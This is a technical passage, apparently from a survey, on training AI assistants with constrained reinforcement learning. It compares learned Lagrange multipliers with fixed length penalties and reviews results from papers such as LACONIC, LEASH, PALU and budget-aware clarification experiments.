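The first two rows meet the budget but solve fewer tasks than it allows, and the last two exceed it. Nothing in the reward favors the middle row, so where training ends up depends on its starting point and on chance. A more precise weight doesn't help, since 0.049 leads to C and 0.051 leads to A.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. The best policy chooses at random between the two available moves at every step, which divides the time equally among the three places. A weighted sum gives each of the two regions its own weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half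 its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region with that weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent can't use the reward to find the best one.

They prove that every policy that solves a constrained problem is among those that tie for best at the matching multiplier, but the tie can include policies that don't solve it. Ties are likely to be common because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no chance, while a constrained one often needs some randomness. When it does, the random policy and a fixed one must earn the same reward at the matching multiplier. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier is enough. It notes an exception for extreme limits. In the three-policy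 example, these are a budget of eight turns, which allows C all the time, and a budget of two, which leaves only A.

Ties are also not a problem where the frontier curves. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the success rate is 0.90 − 0.01·(8 − L)² for L turns, up to eight. The weight that matches a budget of five turns is 0.06. At that weight, five turns is the only best choice, and the success rate is 0.81. An assistant that handles many kinds of request may have a frontier close enough to a smooth curve for a fixed weight to come near any budget, though the designer still has to find that weight.

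Methods that adjust the multiplier during training, which the next section describes, can get around a tie by moving the multiplier back and forth across it. In the example, the policy would alternate between A and C and average five turns over time. But training has to stop at some point, and the final policy may be either A or C. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes the traditional remedy of saving every policy from training and picking one at random for each use. This takes a lot of memory, which would be very expensive for a model with billions of parameters. The guarantee also holds only on average over the random choice, and users would again get an assistant chosen by chance.

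### The argument for replacing penalties with constraints

In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that developers should stop using fixed penalties when they have an explicit target. Their main reasons are that there may be no coefficient that solves the problem, that finding a good one takes repeated training runs, and that a fixed penalty weakens accountability because the limit doesn't appear in the training objective.

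They illustrate the first point with a problem that has a dent like B's. In its simplest form, the task is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit, for x between 0 and 90 degrees. With a limit of 0.6, the best value of cos x is 0.8. Minimizing cos x + c·sin x does not reach that value for any fixed c. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0 degrees, which meets the limit but gives the worst value of cos x. Even the multiplier for the constrained solution, 0.75, fails as a fixed coefficient. A method that adjusts the multiplier found the right answer at each limit they tested, although it needed damping to stop oscillating.

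This example is a weaker objection to fixed penalties for assistants than for a model that must use a single setting. Setting x to 90 degrees 60% of the time and to 0 degrees otherwise gives an average sin x of 0.6 and an average cos x of 0.4, half the value that the constrained method found. If only the averages matter, this mixture is better than the constrained method's solution, just as the coin is better than B, so it doesn't matter that no penalty can reach that solution.

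The tuning argument applies more directly. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50% and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, so none produced an average of 70%. With an adjustable multiplier, the designer chooses how fast the multiplier changes, and 15 of the same 20 values worked as that speed. The adaptive method reached 84% accuracy at the 70% target, while the closest fixed coefficient met the requirement but reached only 74% accuracy. Each adaptive run took about 5% longer to train.

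They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 may well have found a coefficient that worked. So the experiment shows that a limit can be easier to hit with a constraint, but it doesn't show that a penalty can't hit it. It also uses a small classification task, where the cost is much easier to measure than it is in simulated conversations.

Their accountability argument seems weaker to the extent that a designer can write down a limit, train with a fixed penalty and check the result against it. A constraint still has the advantage of steering training towards the limit instead of relying only on the final check.

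The revised paper concedes that fixed penalties are simple and often work well enough. It also concedes that constrained training of neural networks can oscillate or diverge, that its estimates of the quantity being limited are noisy, and that the remedies add settings to tune. Meeting a limit in training also doesn't guarantee meeting it in use, though penalties have the same problem. For example, an assistant could average five turns with simulated users but seven with real ones.

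Their most important concession is that a constraint may be the wrong formulation. They advise designers to first ask whether the quantity is a requirement or a preference, and they accept penalties for preferences.

### When efficiency has a price

Efficiency is often a preference rather than a hard limit. Most operators would accept slightly longer conversations in exchange for many more solved tasks, and would still like to save turns when they are already within budget. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard case for linear weights, in which each objective is a resource that people can buy or sell on an open market, such as computing power.

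Suppose a solved task is worth $2 to the operator and each turn costs 4 cents, so w is 0.02. Per hundred conversations, A is worth $112, B $124, the coin $130 and C $148. A budget of five turns rules out C and gives up $18, for no reason except that someone chose the number five. At this price, the weighted sum states the operator's aim exactly. It is also right never to choose B, because at any constant price per turn A or C is worth more. (Pricing the user's time is harder, and a later section covers it.)

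A budget also doesn't reward savings below the limit. Suppose two policies are both within the limit, and one solves 75% of tasks in five turns while the other solves 74% in two. The budget favors the first, which uses 300 more turns per hundred conversations to solve one more task. Any penalty weight above about 0.0033 per turn favors the second.

If an operator has a fixed amount of computing power, a limit on average use is the right constraint. But such a limit protects individual users poorly, as the coin example shows.

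If designers worry that users lose patience after five turns, they can penalize longer conversations directly. Suppose that the reward subtracts 0.25 from any conversation longer than five turns, and that every conversation takes exactly its policy's average number of turns. A then earns 0.60, B 0.72, C 0.65 and the coin 0.625. A fixed weight now selects B because the penalty is no longer the same for every turn. This fits what Roijers and colleagues call Sutton's reward hypothesis, the view that a single reward signal can express any goal, although they doubt that converting a goal into one is always practical. Here the conversion takes one extra rule. The new penalty gives the assistant no reason to finish in three turns when it could take five, but adding a penalty of 0.01 per turn would fix that and still leave B ahead, at 0.67 against 0.58 for A and 0.57 for C.

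## How constrained training finds its own weight

When a designer sets a budget, the training program has to find the penalty weight that keeps the policy within it. It does this by adding two steps, the last two below, to the ordinary training loop:

1. Sample a batch of rollouts from the current policy.
2. Score each rollout as its task success minus the current multiplier times its cost.
3. Update the policy to make the better rollouts more likely.
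4. Compare the batch's average cost with the budget.
5. Raise the multiplier if the average is over budget, lower it if the average is under, and return to step 1.

In optimization, the policy is the *primal* variable and the multiplier is the *dual* variable, hence the name *primal-dual* training. The simplest rule for the last step is

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(K̄ − b)),

where λ is the multiplier, K̄ is the batch's average cost, b is the budget and η is the *step size*. Without the floor at zero, the program would start to reward long conversations whenever the average stayed under budget for a while.

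Suppose the budget is five turns, the step size is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at 0.02. Real policies change much less between batches than the one in this example.

| Batch | Multiplier used | Reward for a success in 8 turns | Average turns | Over budget by | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 8 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 6 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 4 | −1 | 0.05 |

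The designer still has to choose the step size, η, but Ramirez and colleagues argue that it plays a different role from a penalty coefficient. A poor step size makes the program solve the right problem badly, whereas a poor penalty coefficient changes which problem it solves.

### A token budget for math answers

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, applied the loop to single responses to math problems. They maximize the share of correct answers while keeping the average length at or below a budget of B tokens. The average covers all problems, so hard ones can take more tokens if easy ones take fewer. Their multiplier rule is

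λ ← clip(λ + η·(L̄/B − 1), 0, Λ),

where L̄ is the batch's average length and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and a ceiling Λ. Dividing by B turns the overrun into a fraction of the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and an average of 3,000, λ rises by half of η.

According to the duality theory in the previous section, an answer of length L should receive its success score minus λ·(L − B)/B. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that this linear penalty can make answers too short. When they trained a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a budget of 550 tokens, its answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens and its accuracy fell from 40% to 8% before both recovered.

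The linear cost rewards every token saved, even in answers already well within budget. The multiplier λ should fall and remove that reward, but this takes many batches. Group normalization probably makes this worse. When all attempts at a problem are correct or all are wrong, λ cancels, as a fixed coefficient does, so the pressure to shorten those answers keeps its full strength until λ is exactly zero.

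Their remedy is a clipped cost,

c = max((L − B)/B, 0),

which is zero for any answer within budget. If every attempt at a problem is correct and within budget, they all earn the same reward, and training leaves their length alone. The multiplier rule still uses the unclipped average, in which short answers offset long ones.

The Qwen model reached 37.2% accuracy with either cost, using 576 tokens with the linear cost and 566 with the clipped cost. The choice mattered more for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning on math. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, the clipped cost gave 48.3% accuracy with 2,119 tokens, and the linear cost gave 47.4% with 3,281. Training without a length penalty gave 3,484 tokens, so the linear cost had hardly shortened the answers.

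### What clipping changes

The clipped penalty no longer matches the original problem exactly. Take the three policies from earlier sections, and suppose every conversation takes its policy's average number of turns. With a budget of five turns, policies A and B incur no penalty, while C is penalized for three extra turns. C remains the best policy until the penalty weight reaches 0.06 per extra turn, and after that B is best.

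Training with the clipped penalty can therefore select B, which no fixed penalty per turn could do. B uses exactly five turns, so the multiplier then stops changing. But a coin toss between A and C now earns less reward than B, even though it succeeds more often in the same average number of turns. Half of its conversations are penalized for extra turns, and the other half get no credit for being short.

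Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that clipping lowers success by at most the token budget divided by the maximum answer length. Their main experiment had a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of about 4,000, so success could fall by about 50 percentage points without violating the bound. The bound would be informative only if the maximum were many times the budget.

### The ceiling on the multiplier

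If λ grows too large, a long correct answer can earn less than a short wrong one. A wrong answer within budget earns 0. A correct answer over budget earns 1 − λ·(L − B)/B, which is above 0 only if

λ < B/(L − B).

This limit is lowest for the longest possible answer, of length L_max, so the ceiling is

Λ = B/(L_max − B).

With a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the ceiling is 1.0 for a budget of 2,000, 0.6 for 1,500 and 0.33 for 1,000. Liu, Zhao and colleagues sometimes set it lower, using 0.3 and 0.15 with a budget of 1,500 in their tests of the step size.

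A ceiling can also prevent training from meeting the budget. For an assistant with a budget of five turns and a maximum of 30, the formula gives a ceiling of 5/25 = 0.2, or 0.04 per extra turn. In the three-policy example, the penalty must exceed 0.06 per extra turn before B scores higher than C. The multiplier would rise to its ceiling and stay there while conversations still averaged eight turns. Lowering the maximum to 20 turns raises the ceiling to 0.067 per extra turn, which is enough. The proof that LACONIC's training converges assumes that the ceiling is high enough to enforce the budget and that average length changes smoothly with the multiplier.

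### Results against other methods

Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with a budget of 2,000 tokens and its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a budget of 1,500. They compared LACONIC with GRPO rewarding only correct answers, Arora and Zanette's gated reward, L1 and ThinkPrune. L1 trains a model to meet a target length, either exactly or as a maximum. ThinkPrune trains in stages with a shrinking length limit. The table gives averages over four math tests.

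| Training | DeepScaleR accuracy | DeepScaleR tokens | DeepSeek accuracy | DeepSeek tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% | 5,176 | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| L1, exact target | 44.6% | 3,904 | not tested | not tested |
| L1, maximum | 45.4% | 2,231 | not tested | not tested |
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 47.2% | 3,277 | 43.6% | 4,382 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 | 43.9% | 3,015 |
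| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

LACONIC used 52% and 71% fewer tokens than the two original models, respectively. Much of that saving was not due to LACONIC's method, since GRPO without a length penalty also shortened answers by a third and a half, probably because training cut off every answer at 4,000 tokens. Compared with GRPO, LACONIC saved 29% and 40% of the tokens without losing accuracy. ThinkPrune came close to LACONIC on both models. The comparison includes only one setting of Arora and Zanette's reward, and a larger coefficient would presumably have given shorter answers.

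The method also reduced token use on the larger Qwen3-8B, but accuracy fell. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the model used 1,096 tokens and scored 52.2%, compared with 2,042 tokens and 55.0% under GRPO.

On three tests outside math, LACONIC used 44% fewer tokens than GRPO and scored within a point of it on average. Two of these tests are weak evidence that the model kept its abilities, because its scores of 27% on GPQA and 25% on LSAT questions are close to what guessing would give. MMLU is stronger evidence, since accuracy was 43% under both methods and LACONIC used 31% fewer tokens.

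### Sensitivity to the settings

The next table shows what happened when they changed one setting at a time on DeepScaleR-1.5B.

| Budget | Multiplier | Accuracy | Tokens in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | adaptive | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| 1,750 | adaptive | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| 1,500 | adaptive, step size 0.001 | 47.6% | 2,055 |
| 1,500 | adaptive, step size 0.002 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| 1,500 | adaptive, step size 0.01 | 48.2% | 2,123 |
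| 1,000 | adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| 1,000 | fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| 1,000 | fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| 1,000 | fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |

Changing the step size tenfold shifted the average length by 68 tokens, whereas changing the fixed multiplier fiftyfold shifted it by almost 1,900. This supports the distinction Ramirez and colleagues draw. Halving the ceiling from 0.3 to 0.15 also made little difference.

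The adaptive run with a budget of 1,000 was far more accurate than the fixed run of similar length. A likely reason is that the adaptive multiplier falls towards zero once answers fit the budget, so training can go back to improving accuracy, while a fixed penalty stays in force. The experiments included no fixed weights between 0.01 and 0.05, but linear interpolation between the runs at those two weights would give only about 42% accuracy at 1,643 tokens.

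### What a budget on the average guarantees

In every adaptive run in the table, test answers averaged 23% to 64% longer than the budget, although the average had settled near the budget during training. One reason for the gap is the length limit, which was 4,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in testing. A training answer that would have run to 10,000 tokens counted as 4,000 when the program updated the multiplier. The test problems also had a different mix of difficulty. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, answers averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH test and 3,976 on AIME 2024, and the overall average gives both tests the same weight.

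Smaller budgets still gave shorter answers, but the designer can't predict the final length from the budget. Cutting the budget from 2,000 to 1,750 shortened answers by 52 tokens in testing, and cutting it by another 250 shortened them by another 291.

Even when conversations meet a budget exactly on average, some users' conversations can far exceed it. For example, a budget of five turns is met on average if 90 conversations take three turns each and ten take 23.

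The designer can instead limit how often conversations run over. Each conversation then counts as 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't, and the budget is the share of conversations allowed to exceed it, such as 5%. The same loop can adjust the multiplier. This measure treats conversations of six and sixty turns as equally bad if both exceed the limit, so it may need a second term for the size of the overrun.

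Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested both ideas on multi-turn agents. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code that calls apps, and on BabyAI, a grid world described in text. Each task had its own budget of steps, tool calls or tokens, and the agent was shown at every turn how much remained.

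With a single constraint on the overall average, an agent can break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. For example, if half the budgets are 10 steps and half are 30, an agent that always takes 15 steps complies on average but breaks every tight budget. Lamb and colleagues therefore learn a separate multiplier for each budget, based on how often the agent exceeds it. They cap each multiplier at 1 so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget.

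They measured the share of tasks solved within budget and how far each reward fell short of the best one at each budget, averaged over eight experiments.

| Reward | Average shortfall, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Learned penalty for exceeding the budget, plus a penalty for the size of the overrun | 2.9 |
| 1 for a success within budget, otherwise 0 | 3.3 |
| −1 for any overrun | 6.0 |
| Learned penalty for exceeding the budget, alone | 7.5 |
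| Success only, with training rollouts cut off at the budget | 7.6 |

The combined penalty ranked first, but a simple fixed rule did almost as well. Each setting used only one random seed, so a difference of 0.4 points means little. Giving a reward of −1 for any overrun generally kept agents within budget most often, but they solved fewer tasks within budget.

No reward kept agents within budget every time, so an operator who needs a firm limit on each conversation has to cut off any that reach it. Some conversations that would have succeeded if allowed to continue will then fail. The operator can decide separately whether to use the same cutoff in training. In these experiments, letting rollouts run past the budget and giving them no reward worked better than cutting them off.

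### The shortest answers that are accurate enough

The designer can also reverse the problem by setting a required success rate and training the assistant to minimize the number of turns. In the three-policy example, a required success rate of 0.85 leads to a mixture that uses C five times out of six and averages seven turns. The multiplier now applies to success, and it rises while the success rate is below the requirement.

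*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formulation and simplifies it heavily. Its method, PALU, gives every training problem its own length limit and cuts off any answer that reaches it. PALU lowers the limit if the model succeeded in at least 80% of its attempts at that problem in the previous pass through the data, and otherwise resets it to the maximum of about 16,000 tokens. In effect, the multiplier jumps between two extremes, and the designer never sets a penalty weight.

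How far the limit falls depends on how much the correct answers vary in length. In the main experiment, each cut equals the gap between the longest correct answer and the median one. Suppose seven of eight attempts are correct, the longest takes 7,000 tokens, the next longest 5,000 and the median 3,500. The limit then falls by 3,500 tokens per pass, from 16,000 to 12,500, then 9,000, then 5,500. If the answers haven't become shorter by then, the limit cuts off the longest one. Only 75% of attempts now succeed, so the limit returns to 16,000.

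PALU cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average answer on five tests from 10,280 tokens to 3,537 and raised its accuracy from 48.6% to 56.2%. LACONIC lowered the same model's accuracy by two points, but it had 500 training steps, compared with 6,400 updates for PALU, and a much lower length limit. Gao and colleagues did not include ordinary GRPO on the same problems in their main comparison, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from the length rule.

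The rule adapted well to different subjects. In training on math, logic and science together, two methods with a fixed target of 8,000 tokens did not shorten the small model's science answers, which already averaged about 6,500. PALU shortened answers in all three subjects. Smaller cuts to the length limit kept accuracy steadier but shortened answers more slowly. PALU also needs correct answers of varied length, because if they are all equally long, the limit can't fall without cutting off every one.

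The trained model's average success rate was well below the required 80%, so the requirement does not guarantee that rate in use. Problems that the model solves less than 80% of the time keep the maximum limit.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) applied an adjustable multiplier to the reversed problem, training models to give short answers to grade-school math questions subject to requirements for correctness and format. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 88.7% accuracy with 257 tokens. The same model trained with GDPO, which has fixed weights, used only 127 tokens but reached 76.8%. Without the correctness requirement, training kept shortening answers at the expense of correctness, though different fixed weights might have prevented this.

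A designer might prefer the reversed form when mistakes are serious and there is no natural limit on length. For example, an airline may know that its assistant must get 95% of booking changes right without knowing how many turns that should take. If computing power is fixed, a limit on how much the assistant uses is more suitable. With the reversed form, if the required success rate is out of reach, the weight on success keeps rising until the assistant has almost no reason to save turns.

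### Overshoot and oscillation

In the worked example at the start of this section, the multiplier peaked in the third batch, after the average had already dropped below the budget. This happens because the update rule makes the multiplier equal to the step size times the sum of past overruns, apart from its starting value and the floor at zero. The multiplier stops rising only when the average reaches the budget, and it stays high until enough batches under the budget have offset the earlier overruns. By then it may have pushed the average far below the budget. When the multiplier falls, the average climbs again and the cycle can repeat.

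An assistant's training could then alternate between discouraging useful questions and tolerating pointless ones, so the final policy would again depend on when training stops.

Control engineers know this behavior from machines that react only to accumulated error, which they call *integral control*. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed the standard remedy, a controller with three terms:

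λ = max(0, K_I·I + K_P·Δ + K_D·D).

I is the running sum of overruns, as before. Δ is the current overrun, so its *proportional* term weakens as soon as the average cost falls. D is the increase in average cost since the previous batch, or zero if the cost fell. Its *derivative* term can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit. The designer chooses the three K constants.

With the same three batches as before and K_P = 0.02, the proportional term changes the multiplier as follows.

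| Batch | Over budget by | Multiplier, running sum only | Multiplier with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The new multiplier reacts more strongly at first and is already falling by the second batch.

Stooke and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals while limiting contact with hazards. With the ordinary rule for updating the multiplier, hazard contact oscillated or overshot its limit in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term removed most of this. A much larger step size also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots reached fewer goals.

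In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) drop the derivative term and smooth the proportional one by averaging over recent overruns. They also explain that momentum, a common way to speed up training, tends to make overshoot worse because it raises the multiplier more strongly when the overrun is shrinking and less strongly when it is growing, which is the opposite of the proportional term's effect.

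In one experiment, an image classifier could keep at most 30% of each layer's capacity. The ordinary rule overshot, leaving layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit. The controller kept every layer within two points of it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2% because the classifier had more capacity left.

The smoothing matters when measurements of the constrained quantity are noisy, as they are with a small batch of conversations. In another experiment, an unsmoothed proportional term amplified the noise and made the multiplier unstable. A simpler fix is to reset the multiplier to zero as soon as the constraint holds, but this is also risky with noisy measurements, because one batch of unusually short conversations would switch off the penalty.

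Neither study trained language models. LACONIC uses only the running sum, but its clipped cost limits the damage from overshoot because answers already within budget are not penalized, even when the multiplier stays high for too long.

Group normalization can interfere with all of these controllers, which rely on a higher multiplier λ putting more pressure on cost. If the program adds success and cost before normalizing, the effective weight depends on the spread of the combined reward, as it does with a fixed coefficient, and that spread changes with λ. Girgis and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model reached 73.1% accuracy when they trained it this way and 88.7% when they normalized success and cost separately. LACONIC also adds the two before normalizing and still worked, but λ cancels in some of its groups, which may partly explain why its step size mattered so little.

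### The numbers left to the designer

The budget is the most important choice, and the only one in units that a user or operator would recognize. The length in use can differ from the budget by more than half, so a designer who cares about that length should measure it after training and adjust the budget.

The step size determines how quickly the penalty responds. In LACONIC's rule with a step size of 0.002, each batch that averages twice the budget raises the multiplier by 0.002, so it takes 50 such batches to reach 0.1. A run of 300 steps is long enough for that, but might not be with a much smaller step size. If the designer adds a proportional term, Sohrabi and colleagues suggest starting with a large one and then trying several step sizes. Too large a proportional term can leave the constraint unmet at the end of training.

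The right step size also depends on how the designer scores success. If a solved task earns 100 points instead of 1, the multiplier has to be 100 times larger to have the same effect, and with the same step size it takes about 100 times as long to reach that value. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost part of each update to the size of the reward part. With this correction, training went almost identically when they made rewards ten times larger or smaller.

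The starting weight affects the first few batches of training. Starting at zero, as Stooke and colleagues did, lets the policy work on task success before the penalty builds up. A high starting weight saves tokens from the beginning but may shorten attempts before the policy has learned which steps it needs.

If success is all or nothing, the formula above gives the ceiling, which depends on the maximum length of a rollout. It is worth checking whether the multiplier reaches the ceiling and stays there, because if it does, the penalty weight is effectively fixed for the rest of the run and can no longer rise to bring the average within budget.

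## Experiments that compare learned and fixed weights

A learned multiplier saves the designer from searching for the right penalty coefficient. It is less clear whether it also produces a better assistant than a well-chosen fixed coefficient, because few experiments compare the two properly.

### What a fair comparison needs

The learned-weight and fixed-weight versions should start from the same model and use the same training tasks, length limit, measure of cost and form of penalty. If one version penalizes every token and the other only the tokens over a target, a difference in results could come from the form of penalty rather than from whether the weight was learned or fixed.

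The experimenter then has to compare success rates at the same number of turns, which requires more than one fixed coefficient. Suppose a learned weight gives a success rate of 0.76 at five turns, and a fixed coefficient gives 0.80 at six. Neither is better on both measures. If a second fixed coefficient gives 0.68 at four turns, an operator could toss a coin for each task to choose between the two fixed-weight assistants, and would average a success rate of 0.74 at five turns. The learned weight beats that by 0.02, but a third fixed coefficient that averages five turns might match the learned weight.

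Unequal tuning can also bias the comparison. A learned weight has a starting value, a step size and a ceiling, and an experimenter who tries six combinations of these but only one fixed coefficient favors the learned weight.

Each version also needs several training runs. Lamb and colleagues, who trained the budgeted agents described in the previous section, repeated training for one of their fixed rewards with two more random seeds. At intermediate budgets, the share of tasks solved within budget differed by around ten percentage points across the three agents. For another reward, results differed by a few points between seeds. Many of the differences reported below are no larger than these, and most come from single runs.

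LACONIC's comparison of a learned weight with three fixed multipliers, described in the previous section, meets more of these requirements than most comparisons do. The learned weight clearly performed better, but only one of the three fixed runs produced answers similar in length to those from the learned run.

### LEASH and its constant version

In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used almost the same training loop and clipped penalty as LACONIC, again on single responses to math problems. They paired each learned-weight run with one that kept the multiplier λ at its starting value, 0.1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Both runs in a pair used the same model, data and form of penalty.

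A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the program raises any reward below −1 back to −1. The length penalty therefore can't lower the reward for a wrong answer, so both versions effectively have a success gate. The constant penalty for the smaller model was mild. Its weight of 0.1 and target of 4,000 tokens amount to a penalty of about 0.00125 per 100 excess tokens on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier, since a correct answer here is worth 2 more than a wrong one.

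The table gives averages over four math contests. The changes are relative to the original model and come from unrounded averages.

| Model and target | Weight | Accuracy | Tokens | Change in accuracy, points | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | none | 33.1% | 15,727 | | |
| 1.5B, 4,000 | constant | 31.5% | 6,635 | −1.6 | −57.8% |
| 1.5B, 4,000 | learned | 33.9% | 5,873 | +0.8 | −62.7% |
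| 4B, original | none | 75.5% | 19,553 | | |
| 4B, 12,000 | constant | 73.5% | 15,953 | −2.1 | −18.4% |
| 4B, 12,000 | learned | 74.6% | 14,428 | −1.0 | −26.2% |
| 4B, 8,000 | constant | 69.9% | 12,072 | −5.7 | −38.3% |
| 4B, 8,000 | learned | 70.1% | 12,042 | −5.5 | −38.4% |

On the smaller model, the learned weight scored 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than the fixed weight on each of the four contests and used 11% fewer tokens. On the larger model with the looser target, it scored 1.1 points higher with 10% fewer tokens. With the tighter target, the two were practically tied.

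In the first two settings, the learned version produced shorter and more accurate answers than the constant one. This partly answers the objection that Li and colleagues tried only one constant per setting. A larger constant would probably have shortened the answers further, but it would normally have lowered accuracy too, which would widen the accuracy gap at equal length.

That argument assumes that accuracy falls steadily as the coefficient grows, but single runs often don't follow that pattern. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, the run with the largest weight on wrong answers was the last of the penalized runs to collapse. The constant of 0.1 may also have been a poor choice. Training answers for the smaller model averaged about 9,000 tokens at first, more than twice the target. With a step size of 0.005, each batch of that length raises λ by about 0.006, so the learned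 weight could have doubled within 16 batches. Much of the early training therefore compared a weight of 0.1 with a considerably larger one. Runs at constants of 0.2 and 0.4 would have shown whether the extra strength was enough.

The tie at the tighter target is puzzling. Li and colleagues used a step size of 0.05 there, ten times the value in the other two settings. If training answers were about as long as test answers, λ would have risen from 0.2 to its ceiling of 1 in about a dozen batches. Yet the final lengths differ by only 30 tokens, so a weight that was sometimes several times larger apparently made no difference to the result.

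Li and colleagues also tested the models on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of questions mostly outside math. With the looser target, the constant version of the larger model scored slightly higher than the learned version (71.2% against 70.4%) but used more tokens (5,742 against 5,541). In the paper's text, Li and colleagues credit the learned version with a gain of 1.3 points and a 16.9% cut in tokens, but their table lists those figures for the constant version. With the tighter target, the learned version scored 1.8 points higher with almost the same number of tokens. On the smaller model, it scored 0.4 points higher with 12% fewer tokens, though that model's GPQA scores of 22% to 23% are no better than guessing.

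### A coding assistant that learns when to ask

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, applied a learned weight in a setting much closer to a conversation. Their assistant, a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family, receives a programming task whose description is ambiguous, contradictory or cut off, sometimes in two or three of these ways at once. At each turn it either asks the user a question or submits code, which ends the conversation. Success is the share of hidden tests that the code passes.

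Training limits two quantities, each with its own multiplier. The first is the number of separate questions, so the assistant can't lower the count by packing three into one message. The second is the number of turns, with a budget of four. Rajput and Vogelstein trained ten assistants at seven question budgets: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 per task on average. They trained two assistants with different random seeds at each of the budgets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and one at each of the others. The test set had 417 tasks.

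| Question budget | Run | Questions per task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | both | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | first | 0.78 | 76.1% |
| 0.75 | second | 0.72 | 74.8% |
| 1 | first | 0.86 | 77.8% |
| 1 | second | 1.07 | 76.4% |

The budgets limited the number of questions approximately. One run with a budget of 0.75 questions per task went slightly over, and one with a budget of 1 went clearly over. The run with a budget of 0.25 asked 0.42 questions per task in testing, and the run with a budget of zero never stopped asking questions. These last two runs passed fewer tests than the untrained model.

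The way the program combines its signals may explain the poor results at these low budgets. It normalizes success and questions separately, adds them with the multiplier as the weight on questions, and normalizes the sum again. At a multiplier of 3, success ends up with a weight of about 0.32 and questions with 0.95. With a budget of zero, the multiplier reaches 3 after about 35 of the 80 training batches if the assistant keeps asking at its original rate. From then on, training mostly discourages questions and does little to improve the code. The update also leaves out the marker the assistant uses to choose between asking and answering, so training changes that choice only indirectly, through the wording of the questions. This may be why asking was so hard to suppress.

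For budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, the multiplier on questions rose early and settled at a positive value. At a budget of 1 it was only occasionally positive, and at larger budgets it stayed at about zero because the assistant was already within budget. The turn multiplier was zero at every update in every run because no batch averaged more than 3.33 turns, which is below the limit of four. The experiment therefore tests only the constraint on questions and does not show how two multipliers behave together.

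#### Does the evidence support the title?

With a budget of 0.75, both runs asked fewer questions and passed more tests than the untrained model, and Rajput and Vogelstein report that each difference is statistically significant. At 0.5, the assistants asked about half as many questions as the untrained model, with no reliable change in success. At 1, they passed more tests but did not ask fewer questions. The significance tests treat the 417 tasks as independent, although they are variants of at most 100 original problems, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

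The untrained model is a weak baseline, however. In one example, it asks whether the "high" of a triangle means its height, then submits the formula without a function around it, which fails every test. The trained assistant submits the same formula as a working function without asking anything. Almost any training on these tests would correct such errors. The runs with budgets of 1.5 and 2 confirm that much of the gain doesn't come from the multiplier, since they passed more tests than the untrained model with hardly any pressure to ask fewer questions. Even in conversations without a question, the assistants with a budget of 1 passed 81.1% of tests and the untrained model passed 73.7%, though the two didn't skip questions on the same tasks.

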